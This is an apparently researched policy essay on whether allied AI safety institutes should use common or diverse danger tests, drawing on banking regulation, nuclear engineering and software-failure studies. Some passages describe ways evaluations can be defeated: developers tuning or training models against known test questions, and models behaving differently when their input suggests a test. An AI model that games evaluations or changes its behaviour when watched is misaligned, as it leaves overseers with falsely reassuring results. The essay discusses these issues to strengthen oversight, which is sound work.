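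$$P(\text{all } n \text{ miss}) = \beta p + (1-\beta p)\,q^{\,n},$$

where *q* is the chance that a tester misses for reasons of its own, at whatever value keeps its overall miss rate at *p*. For *p* = 0.1, the number of dangerous models that get past every tester, out of 100,000, is as follows.

| Testers | No shared misses | A tenth shared | Half shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
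| 2 | 1,000 | 1,818 | 5,263 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,074 | 5,014 |
| 5 | 1 | 1,001 | 5,000 |

If each tester misses one dangerous model in ten and a tenth of those misses are shared, five testers will all miss about one in 100, a thousand times as many as five independent testers would. The correlation between any two of the tests would still be only about 0.09, which most people would take for near-independence. Adding testers after the third hardly helps, because they cannot remove a shared cause. Cutting the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would reduce joint misses to about one in 1,000, which is the best numerical reason for making tests deliberately different instead of merely separate. The same table also weakens the case for national tests if half of all misses are already shared, because four extra institutes would then only halve the number of dangerous models that escape. The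 size of the shared fraction can only be found by measuring it.

Shared data is one likely cause of shared blind spots. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies classifiers that all fail on the same case. Some of these failures come from randomness in the learning procedure, and running it again can fix them. Others occur because the training sample happened to contain nothing like that case, and fixing those generally takes more data. A set of test questions can have the same kind of gap. Suppose one in every hundred questions that a tester might write would expose a particular danger. A random set of 100 questions then has a 37% chance of containing none of them. If five institutes share that set, there is a 37% chance that they all miss the danger. If each draws its own 100, the chance that all five miss it is less than 1%. But one shared test containing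 all 500 questions would do equally well, so this is an argument against sharing a small pool of questions, not against sharing itself.

### Individual gains, collective losses

Institutes might not keep different tests of their own accord, even if the benefit is this large. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) explains why, using a model in which two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm, which is more accurate than the humans but gives both firms the same list. Chance decides which firm picks first, and each hires the best candidate still available on its list.

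The firm that picks first does better with the algorithm. If the second firm also uses it, that firm usually gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, it would get that evaluator's first choice, unless the first firm had already hired that person. In many models of ranking, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the second ranking's first choice is better on average than the first ranking's second choice. In these models, a committee with two posts to fill would do well to hire its first choice and then rank the remaining candidates again from scratch.

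Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the firms can both end up worse off by adopting a more accurate algorithm if a fresh list has this advantage and a firm picking second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. However good the human evaluators are, there is then some more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose whatever the other does, although both would hire better people on average if they both kept their own evaluators. Each firm chooses the algorithm because its gain when it picks first outweighs its loss when it picks second.

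The proof shows that a loss is possible, but the losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's worked examples are small. In one, with three candidates, the firms do about 4% worse. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg and Raghavan can also construct cases in which sharing turns a positive total into a negative one. But under one standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference, and under another, with 15 candidates, a firm does better by using its rival's list.

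Safety institutes can face a similar incentive, although the theorem does not apply to them directly because they don't compete for models as firms compete for staff. Suppose Ottawa and Tokyo have independent tests that each miss ten dangerous models in 100, and both are offered a common test that misses eight. Each institute improves its own record by switching, and a minister who asks only about the national miss rate will tell it to switch. If both do, the number of dangerous models that get past both institutes rises from one in 100 to eight in 100. The best arrangement is for only one of them to switch, which lets eight in 1,000 past both, but neither wants to keep the worse test. Unlike the firms in the model, governments can talk to each other and agree who will use which test.

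Raghavan has since co-written the most thorough reply to such worries, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). It points out that separate decision-makers tend to make the same mistakes anyway. It also reports that when firms can choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the best achievable outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which also studies a hiring market, concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

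In hiring, competition helps limit the damage from a shared algorithm, because a firm can hire good people whom everyone else's algorithm overlooked. An institute that finds a danger nobody else found gets no comparable reward, and it has to justify the finding to nine allies and an unhappy developer. A limit on the loss of average quality is also less reassuring in safety testing, where one missed model could do most of the harm.

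Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture is a lack of exploration. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options with unknown success rates, each picking whichever had done better so far. When everyone could see all the earlier results, an unlucky early run could turn everyone away from the better option. Separate groups that could not see each other's results were more likely to collect enough evidence between them to identify it. If allied institutes behaved the same way, they might all abandon a promising method for testing agents after one failed pilot.

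The groups in the simulation did better because they kept their results from each other, whereas allied governments have promised to share theirs. Governments could get the same benefit by paying some institutes to try unproven methods. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that commercial platforms would experiment much in this way, since their users want the best option today, but a publicly funded institute can be more patient.

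### Building models for the test

A single test also gives developers a single target. Goodhart's law, in its popular form, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Hedden and Raghavan describe an earlier model in which people can either improve their real quality, which raises all their scores a little, or game one measure, which raises only that score but by a lot. Gaming therefore works best when there is only one measure.

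Suppose a developer can spend a month training a model on the style of one danger test, which lowers its score on that test by 30 points, or removing the model's dangerous knowledge, which lowers its score on every test by 10. If one common test decides whether the model can go on sale, gaming that test lowers the score three times as much as removing the knowledge. If five tests count equally, gaming one of them lowers the average by only six points, and removing the knowledge becomes the better use of the month.

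Developers already tune models to ordinary benchmarks. Deshmukh recalls that Meta submitted a specially optimised version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena, a public ranking based on people's preferences, while the version it released reportedly performed worse. Developers can also tune to a danger test without meaning to cheat. For example, engineers who train a model to refuse a familiar set of chemistry questions may believe they have made it safe.

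*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats the declining usefulness of benchmarks as an unavoidable result of publishing them, and recommends that independent bodies withhold test sets and control access to them. Separate national tests would limit the damage from a leak. If ten governments share one secret set, a leak from any of them spoils it for all ten, whereas if each has its own, a leak spoils only one of the ten tests.

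Keeping national tests different helps only if developers have to face all of them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the credit rating agencies that rated their securities. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recount in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a bank that could not get the top rating from one agency went to another. Having several agencies made the ratings less reliable because the banks chose among them. Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay into a fund whose independent administrator picks the evaluator. Allied governments have nothing like this, so developers can still largely choose who tests them.

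### How the Basel rules steered banks

The best-known case of a common international rule that may have spread a failure is in banking. Since 1988, the Basel Accords have set how much capital banks must hold against what they lend and buy. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses. Romano (2019) argues in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* that these rules helped turn an American housing crisis into a global one.

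Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank needed $80 of capital to lend $1,000 to a business, $40 to lend the same amount to a homeowner, and $16 to buy $1,000 of highly rated securities backed by a pool of mortgages. The capital behind a single $1,000 mortgage could therefore support $2,500 of mortgage securities. Banks in many countries faced this incentive and bought the securities, paying for many of them with short-term borrowing, including asset-backed commercial paper. At the start of 2007, commercial banks sponsored $714 billion of such paper funded in dollars, and banks outside the United States accounted for $412 billion of it. When American borrowers began to default, the banks' similar risk models led them to sell similar assets at the same time, which pushed prices down further.

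The favourable treatment of mortgages had made sense in the 1980s, when lenders gave them mainly to people with good credit. By the mid-2000s, lenders were also giving them to people who could repay only if house prices kept rising. The securities made from these riskier loans received the same high ratings, so the capital requirement stayed low. Romano suspects that regulators were slow to reconsider partly because changing an international standard required so many countries to agree.

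For AI, the closer parallel is with every developer building the same danger into its models, rather than with ten governments missing the same danger. A common test that decides whether a model can be sold would change what developers do, as the Basel rules changed what banks did. If the test consisted of typed chemistry questions, developers would all work on those, and their models might share a weakness that appears only when a model runs laboratory software. Different national tests would lead developers to work on a wider range of problems.

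Romano's causal claim is open to dispute. Her main evidence is that banks held more mortgage securities than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds, which did not follow Basel. But as she notes, banks also created these securities and kept them until they could sell them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. Banks might have grown alike without any common rule. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, share her concern and criticise the later Basel III rules for ignoring the lack of diversity among banks. But according to the summary of their argument in *Appreciating diversity*, banks also copy each other because a government is likely to rescue banks that fail together, and because no bank bears the full cost of adding to the shared risk. Romano accepts that herding happens without regulation, but replies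 that Basel steered banks towards the same assets.

Romano also concedes that American regulators could have raised the requirement for their own banks but did not, partly because politicians of both parties wanted more people to own homes. Allied governments are likewise free to write their own AI tests now, but this freedom does little good if none of them uses it. She also thinks countries could safely share a simple leverage ratio, which requires the same capital whatever a bank buys. Basel's common rule was therefore a problem because it rewarded one particular choice. A common AI test would steer developers less if they could not predict what was in it.

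Romano would keep the common rules. Her earlier article, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014), proposes letting a country depart from Basel if other members review and approve its plan. They would then monitor the results and withdraw permission if the departure increased the risk to the whole system. AI institutes could copy this by using a common test as the default and approving national alternatives. The weakness is that a country with an unusual idea would need approval from countries that had not thought of it.

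### When one better test beats two

The arithmetic that favours different tests assumes that a common test would be no better than the national ones. But governments that pool their money and staff should be able to build a better test than any of them could alone. If the common test has miss rate *m*, it does better than two separate tests with miss rate *p* whenever the correlation between their misses exceeds

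$$\rho^* = \frac{m-p^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

If pooling halves the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.05, the break-even correlation is about 0.44. If the correlation between the two national tests is higher than that, the common test lets fewer dangerous models through and probably costs less. If pooling reduces the miss rate only to 0.08, the break-even correlation rises to 0.78, and separate tests are usually the better choice. If pooling reduces the miss rate to 0.02, the common test is better at any correlation above 0.11.

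The more separate tests there are, the better a common test must be to beat them. Under the beta-factor model, a common test with a miss rate of 0.05 beats five separate tests only if at least about half of their misses are shared. Nobody has measured how much pooling would improve a real danger test, so it is only an assumption that pooling halves the miss rate. The assumption isn't far-fetched for hacking tests, given how much more AISI found when it used a larger token budget.

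Allies could also try to get both advantages by combining several different tests into one common set. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this for hiring, with 1,000 candidates and firms that could estimate each candidate's quality only roughly. Firms that shared the average of all their separate estimates hired the best people. Firms that each relied on their own estimate did almost as well, and firms that all relied on a single estimate did worst. Allied institutes could do the same by writing five tests, each in a different way, and running all of them on every model.

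This is a strong reply, but averaging five tests saves less money than using one common test, because somebody still has to write and maintain all five. Averaging is also risky when the aim is to find a danger. If one test exposes a model's ability to help make a weapon and four do not, the average score may look harmless, so a cautious government would act on the worst result instead.

### Too many alarms

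Acting on the worst result means stopping more harmless models. If any one of five independent testers can block a release, and each wrongly raises the alarm on 5% of safe models, the share of safe models blocked is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23.$$

A single common test with the same error rate would block 5% of safe systems. Five independent testers are unlikely to all miss a danger, but it is more likely that at least one will raise a false alarm. Developers would have reason to complain, and officials who had seen many false alarms might stop taking warnings seriously.

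Requiring two alarms before blocking a release would cut the share of safe models wrongly blocked from 23% to about 2%. More dangerous models would get through, but the increase looks small. If the testers' misses were fully independent, 46 dangerous models in 100,000 would get through instead of one. If a tenth of misses were shared, the number would rise only from 1,001 to 1,031, because shared misses would already account for nearly all the dangerous models that get through.

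But this calculation assumes that all testers are equally able to spot any given danger and that chance determines which of them miss it. Gaikwad's argument for outside evaluators assumes instead that some dangers are visible only to people from a particular place or profession. A two-alarm rule would consistently let those dangers through if only one institute could see them. It would also require a government to let a model go on sale when its own testers had found a danger but its allies had not. Governments could instead respond to a single alarm by having other institutes read the model's answers and try to reproduce the finding before anyone blocks the release. On the same figures, they would have to do this for about 20 of every 100 safe models.

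## The case for common reporting with different tests

To reproduce another institute's finding, testers need to know which model version it tested, what prompts it used and how it marked the answers. Institutes can share this information and still write their own questions. This suggests a middle position, in which governments standardise how they exchange information but vary how they look for dangers. They would share a vocabulary, a logging method, a report format, a list of incident types and the terms on which developers give them access to models. They would use different threat models (accounts of who might cause what harm, and how), test items, elicitation methods, graders and teams.

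The closest official text is *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper by Canada's AI safety institute that the country's industry ministry, ISED, published alongside the Network's July guidance. It calls for evaluators to report at least the purpose of a test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. If a language model marked the answers, the report should give that model's version and prompt. The paper supports consistent reporting but warns that overly rigid alignment could encourage gaming or limit innovation. It does not call for different tests. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a report on the site of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, comes closer by proposing public tools, accreditation and clear guidelines to support a diverse market of test developers.

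The documents of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science are compatible with most of the middle position. The Network tells evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and a separate log of the LLM judge's decisions. These logs make a second opinion easier to get. In the nerve-agent example, a chemist in Tokyo could read Ottawa's stored answers and see that the procedure was correct, without access to the model. The members also agree that report templates help.

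The rule that scoring "should always be comparable" pushes countries towards using one grader. They can keep scores comparable without relying on that grader alone by marking the answers twice, once with a common grader for comparison and once with their own to look for danger. If the two graders disagree sharply, a person should read the answers.

### Comparing scores from different tests

Examination boards face a similar problem every year. They can't reuse last year's questions, since pupils have seen them, but a grade should mean the same thing from one year to the next. One solution is to put a small set of identical questions, called an anchor set, in both years' papers. If this year's pupils do as well as last year's on the anchor set but worse on the rest, the new paper is probably harder. The board can then adjust the marks, a process called equating.

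Allied institutes could do the same, with each country running a shared anchor set and its own private pool of questions. Two institutes that can test the same model hardly need the anchor, because they can compare their tests directly. But developers may well give them access to different models. Suppose Ottawa tests model A and Tokyo tests model B, with these results.

| | Shared questions | Private questions |
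|---|---|---|
| Model A, tested in Ottawa | 60% | 50% |
| Model B, tested in Tokyo | 75% | 50% |

The two private scores are equal, but B did better on the shared questions, so Tokyo's private questions must be harder than Ottawa's. A standard method for working out how much harder, the Rasch model, treats the odds of a correct answer as the model's ability *a* divided by the question's difficulty *d*:

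$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{a}{d}.$$

For simplicity, suppose all questions within a set are equally hard. Model A's odds are 1.5 to 1 on the shared questions and 1 to 1 on Ottawa's private ones, so switching to Ottawa's multiplies the odds by two-thirds. Model B's odds on the shared questions are 3 to 1. Two-thirds of that is 2 to 1, so B would probably score about 67% on Ottawa's private test, which it has never taken.

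The estimate is rough. In ISED's example, a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. Equating combines three such scores. With 100 shared questions and 200 private ones in Ottawa, B's estimated 67% could be anywhere from about 51% to 80%. With 400 shared questions, the range narrows to 57–75%. That is enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but not to rank two similar ones.

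Institutes also have to run the anchor under the same conditions. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that prompt formats, settings and the software environment are part of what a test measures. Each institute could therefore run the anchor twice, first with agreed settings to link the scales, and then with its own best prompts. If Tokyo's institute elicits much more capability from a model on the second run than Ottawa's does from the same model, Ottawa's needs to improve its elicitation.

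An anchor made of question-and-answer tests need not cost much. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that researchers can shrink such benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200. Agent benchmarks are much harder to shrink. One method keeps only the tasks that earlier models completed 30 to 70% of the time. This preserves the ranking of models but cuts the number of tasks only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. An anchor drawn from 100 agent tasks would still need about 30 to 50 of them, and each run is long and expensive.

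The worst weakness is that every country holds the anchor questions, so they are the part most likely to leak. Suppose B's developer trains it to refuse these shared questions, and its score on them falls from 75% to 25% while its score on Tokyo's private questions stays at 50%. The equating formula would then treat Tokyo's questions as very easy and predict a score of only 18% on Ottawa's test, instead of 67%. An institute that trusted the equated score would dismiss a real warning. Governments should therefore use equated scores only for comparison and base warnings on each country's raw private result.

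The private pool can help expose the leak. ISED recommends keeping some test data private and using a model's performance on it as a control. If a new version's score drops sharply on the shared questions but not on the private ones, the developer needs to explain the difference. ISED thinks a large proportion of a test set must stay private to reduce contamination substantially, because developers can use the released questions to generate similar ones for training. Evaluators have not yet settled how large that proportion should be.

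### Estimating what two teams both missed

Separate teams that describe faults in the same way can also estimate how many faults neither has found, based on how many both found. Ecologists use this method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose two teams search a model's safeguards for weaknesses. One finds 20 and the other 15, and 10 are the same. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, which suggests that it finds about half of all the weaknesses there are. If its 15 are half the total, the total is 30:

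$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30.$$

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of weaknesses each team found, and *m* is the number both found. Together the teams found 25 different weaknesses, so about five remain undiscovered. With numbers this small, the true total could be anywhere from 25 to about 36 because of chance alone.

The estimate assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a weakness the first team found than one it missed. This is rarely true, because some weaknesses are more obvious than others and teams with similar training try similar things first. Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses. Every team finds the 20 most obvious, but has only a 5% chance of finding each of the other 80. Two teams will then find about 24 each, and about 20 of these will be the same, nearly all of them obvious ones. From these figures, the formula estimates a total of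 about 29 weaknesses. Since the teams have found about 28 between them, they would conclude that only about one was left, when there were actually about 72.

More generally, if *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of the *N* weaknesses that each team finds, and *c* is the covariance between the teams' chances of finding a given weakness, the estimate comes out at roughly

$$\hat N \approx N\,\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+c}.$$

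When both teams tend to find the same things, *c* is positive and the estimate is too low, so it is best read as a minimum. A large estimate of what remains is a good reason to keep looking, but a small one is weak evidence of safety. If the teams divide the work, with one trying Kiswahili slang and the other attacking the software around the model, *c* is negative and the estimate is too high. If their findings don't overlap at all, the formula gives no estimate. Two institutes that want to use it should let their teams search the same areas independently for part of the time.

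The countries also need to agree on when two faults are the same. If Canada records a fault as "role-play jailbreak" and Japan records the same fault as "persona attack", they may miss the overlap, count one weakness twice and overestimate how many weaknesses remain. They therefore need a shared list of incident types, even though their tests differ.

### How nuclear regulators classify differences

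"Different tests" is a vague instruction, and nuclear engineers have spent decades trying to make a similar one precise. Reactors have several copies of the protection systems that shut them down in an emergency, in case one fails. Copies protect well against corrosion and wear, but when computers began to replace analogue equipment, one programming error could disable every copy at once. Preckshot's 1994 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (NUREG/CR-6303), set out six kinds of diversity. The right-hand column of the table below applies his categories to AI.

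| Kind of diversity | In a reactor | In AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Different approaches to the same problem | Typed questions in one country, a human uplift study in another |
| Equipment | Computers from different makers | LLM judges from different companies |
| Software | Separately written programs to decide when to shut down | Separately written test code |
| Functional | Systems with different jobs that both help to cool the core | One test of what a model knows, another of whether its safeguards hold |
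| Signal | Readings of pressure and of neutron flux | The model's final answers and the record of its actions |
| Human | Separate designers and maintenance staff | Separate teams to list harms and write questions |

Preckshot warns that differences can be superficial. Computers from two makers may contain the same chips, and two suppliers may sell the same circuit board under different labels. Likewise, two LLM judges with different brand names may run on the same model. Preckshot also doubts that separate programming teams reliably make different mistakes, though he had little data.

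His method may be more useful to AI institutes than his categories. An engineer divides the protection system into blocks, assumes all blocks of one kind fail together, and checks whether something else would still protect the reactor. If nothing would, the NRC requires a different means of doing the job that is unlikely to fail for the same reason. Allied institutes could do this on paper before a test begins. They could assume the common LLM judge is worthless and list the dangers that no institute would then catch. They could repeat this for the shared software, the anchor set and the use of English.

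The backup can be a lower-grade system than the main one, as long as it is good enough for the job. A small institute could therefore help by running a modest test that doesn't use the common judge, even if the test is less precise than the others.

The 1994 guidance was hard to apply. The six kinds of diversity and their many criteria allowed many combinations, and nobody had said which were acceptable. Plant operators generally concluded that human diversity was the only kind they could rely on to satisfy the regulator. The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007, 2010) set out to answer the question "how much diversity is enough?" The researchers, mostly from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, studied nine nuclear plants in eight countries and territories, as well as aircraft, spacecraft, railways and chemical plants. They grouped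 the acceptable combinations into three strategies.

Strategy A combines fundamentally different technologies. For example, Sizewell, a British nuclear plant, has a main protection system that runs on microprocessors and a second one that is analogue. Strategy B combines different approaches within one technology, such as an ordinary processor and a chip whose circuits engineers configure for the task. Strategy C uses different designs of the same kind of component, such as two makes of microprocessor. In all three strategies, different companies must design the systems, and the systems must respond to different physical measurements. A fundamental change of technology brings many other differences with it, so Strategy C, which lacks that change, needs more differences to be added deliberately.

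For AI, the equivalent of strategy A would be to combine an automated test with a human uplift study in a laboratory. Strategy B might combine typed questions with a test in which the model acts as an agent, and strategy C might use two sets of typed questions with different judges. If allied governments only tell their institutes to write their own tests, they will probably end up with strategy C or something weaker, since many institutes would run their questions in the same free software. They would get more from first deciding which country will use which method.

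The nuclear strategies rest on engineering practice and expert judgement, and the researchers did not measure how many joint failures each strategy prevents. The regulator, the NRC, still takes the danger seriously. Its *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) is the ninth revision of its guidance on hidden design defects that could make digital safety systems fail together. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) gives the general principle that engineers use more diversity when they are less certain or when failure would be worse. Both reasons apply to governments testing AI for dangerous abilities.

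### Who pays

Common reporting with different tests saves less money than a common test. Institutes can share the cost of an anchor set, a report format and basic software, but each has to write its own questions, check its own graders and run its own tests. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) separates the cost of developing a test from the cost of running it. When institutes use different tests, they collectively pay both costs several times.

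The same paper proposes that an evaluation is necessary only if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. This rule works against diversity if officials apply it to one test at a time. If Ottawa's test misses 8% of dangerous models and Tokyo's misses 10% and costs more, Tokyo's looks unnecessary, even if it would catch most of the models Ottawa's misses. The paper acknowledges that effectiveness has several dimensions, and that a test may be more informative about some risks than others. Officials would do better to ask what each test adds to the ones they already have. This question matters most in Europe, where the law requires developers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks. EU staff helped to write the paper, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026).

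Testing in tiers would cost less. The Commission's Joint Research Centre, or JRC, recommends reserving the more rigorous and costly safety evaluations for certain models. Under the middle position, every institute could run the cheap anchor on every model, and two or three could run their expensive private tests on those that looked most capable. But if selection depended only on the anchor, a model that scored badly on the shared questions because of a faulty grader would never reach the private tests. Some models therefore need to be selected another way, such as by random sample or at any institute's request.

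Some governments are already paying for separate testing capacity. The EU, though not a typical member of the Network, announced a €9 million tender in July 2025 to support technical evaluation of models, according to Pulse-Z's *The benchmark game*. A year later, the European Commission presented a plan to establish an EU capacity to evaluate advanced models and to build secure places to test them, according to MLex's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity, AI sets out model evaluations* (2026).

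### Can small institutes build private tests?

The record of the Network's joint exercises suggests that small institutes can write useful questions but struggle to control the rest of the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did in the three exercises that the Network has published. In each one, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for a test of agents in July 2025, but the published reports credit the lead institutes with running them. Neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented run of its own in any of the three exercises. National poverty is unlikely to be the reason in Canada's case, but the documents don't show whether Canada chose this role.

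These exercises varied some of the questions and languages but used the same scoring tools. In the agent test, the automated judge was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues can't show that the division of work caused this, but they point out that the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the scoring. Their finding supports varying the graders as well as the questions. They recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

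A small team can build and run some private tests. For SAfriSenti, one of the African projects that Adan and colleagues studied, South African researchers built and ran a language benchmark on university computers and some rented ones, with no outside funding. Relying on volunteers to label the data limited its size. Testing whether a model would help someone make bioweapons would need scarcer experts and tighter security, so most small institutes would do better to start with dangers they know more about than anyone else, such as fraud in local languages.

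The French institute advises evaluators to start from the decision that a test will inform, which leads to a similar choice. Kenya might justify writing 50 private questions on mobile-money fraud, but not a second-rate copy of a British hacking test. According to UK AISI, the French also want evaluators to state the limits of their work in their reports. In a shared system, other countries could then see which dangers nobody has yet examined in depth. But if every small institute stops after the same light test, they will all miss whatever only a long test reveals. The institutes therefore need to run different light tests, and somebody has to fund the long ones.

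Institutes can also hire outside developers. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* lists four ways to get tests built, including government work with contractors and grants to third parties. Outside developers would help small countries, but if six of these countries hire the same specialist firm, they may all get versions of the same test.

### Secret questions still need checking

A private test can be wrong for years without anyone outside noticing. Its questions may be ambiguous, or its answer key may contain errors. A developer that gets an unwelcome result can also fairly object that it can't respond to evidence it hasn't seen.

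ISED proposes different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as other governments, and for the developer. For a sensitive dataset, the public report would describe how the evaluators created and validated the data, perhaps with invented examples. Other members of the Network could see more under suitable controls, and the developer could receive details of the weaknesses it needs to fix. Governments may not want to share even this much. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that it is in the two institutes' interest to share some kinds of information with the Network, withhold others, and decide on the rest case by case.

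As a more limited check, two countries could let one outside examiner read a random sample of questions, answers and marks. If 10% of the questions are defective, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of containing at least one, though the examiner still has to recognise it. Institutes could also publish old questions once they have replaced them, as examination boards do with past papers, except where the questions would help someone build a weapon. They would have to replace questions anyway, because a test that runs on a developer's servers may leave a copy of the questions there. The Network also suggests agreeing on the method and a draft report before testing begins, which would make it harder for an institute to change a secret test to get the result it wanted.

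### The coordinator as a common point of failure

Somebody has to make sure that the tests differ, because without a coordinator, ten institutes may independently pick the same LLM judge. But a coordinator that sees all the questions becomes the best target for anyone trying to steal them, and any danger it overlooks may be missing from every country's plan.

Institutes can get most of the benefit of common reporting without sharing their test questions. A register of each test's method, languages, threat model, software and type of grader would show that eight of ten institutes depend on the same grader, and the Network could then ask some of them to change. Members could also rotate the role of coordinator, which Britain holds in 2026, and keep part of each institute's budget outside the common plan for tests that the coordinator considers a waste of money.

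The shared reporting system can fail too. If its list of incident types has no entry for a new kind of danger, ten institutes may each file an early sign of it under "other" without anyone connecting the reports. Every report should therefore have space for a plain description of anything odd, and someone should compare the descriptions from all the institutes.

Common access to models carries a less obvious risk. The Network's guidance warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state, and that a model may behave differently when something in its input suggests a test. If a developer gives all ten institutes the same faulty copy, or if their shared software always opens with the same instruction that suggests a test, all ten can get the same falsely reassuring results, even if each uses its own private questions. At least one institute should therefore buy access to the released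 model as an ordinary customer and compare the results.

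## Do separately built tests fail independently?

A country with a sound copy of the model still gains little from paying for its own test if that test misses the same dangers as everyone else's. Nobody has measured how often national AI tests share these blind spots. But software engineers have studied shared failures in computer programs for forty years, and since 2025 several groups have studied them in language models, which mark the answers in many AI tests.

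### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In the 1980s many engineers hoped to make software safer through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on one input in a million. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways did the same for signals around Gothenburg.

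*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the first experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from the same specification. Each program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile by checking fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size. The students could use any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other.

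Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Given the programs' individual failure rates, if failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The real figure was about 100 standard deviations higher, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

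All the common faults found in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities, so distance between the programmers made no difference. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not in a computer's limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the 45 faults affected two or more programs.

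In the worst pairs, the second program added no protection. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of those and 613 others. Running both would have produced at least one correct answer no more often than running the Virginia program alone. Yet the correlation between their failures is only 0.59, the highest possible for two programs with such different failure rates. A second test can therefore add nothing even when its failures are only moderately correlated with those of the first.

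Most pairs did much better. Knight and Leveson's tables imply an average correlation of about 0.04 across the 90 pairs of one Virginia and one Irvine program that each sometimes failed. Only two pairs are above 0.5. If pooling the teams' effort would have halved such a low failure rate, 0.5 is roughly the break-even correlation, above which one better program beats two separate ones. Averaged over all pairs, a second program was right on about 98% of the inputs on which the first had failed. One poor program accounts for half of all the failures, but without it the figure is still at least 96%.

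So the programs did not fail independently, but a second one was still well worth having. We can't safely assume the same of AI tests, because a test that misses one dangerous model in ten is far less reliable than these programs, which failed on average seven times in ten thousand.

### The quarrel over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students dismissed the experiment as a casual classroom exercise that did not use the real method. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a much stricter process, with diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules for isolating the teams. The critics thought that 200 acceptance cases were too few and that a six-page specification left little room for different designs. They also pointed to a later UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages,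 where the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults cannot test independence, because programs often fail on the same input through different mistakes, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. Testing independence requires running the programs and counting their joint failures, and the UCLA group had published no such count. Its specification was 64 pages long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ. Experience didn't seem to prevent coincident errors either. A participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience made errors that coincided with those of a student who had none.

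The critics' best evidence was a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to UCLA's. The group that analysed it included one of the critics, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. That should have settled whether anyone may assume independence without evidence. Whether a stricter process would reduce the number of joint failures remained open, and Knight and Leveson acknowledged that no data existed on this.

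The 64-page specification is a warning for AI institutes because the more a common method prescribes, the less their tests can differ, even if each institute writes its own questions. Testing a program more thoroughly may not solve the problem. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. They suggest that people who write test cases tend to overlook the same things as people who write programs.

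### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

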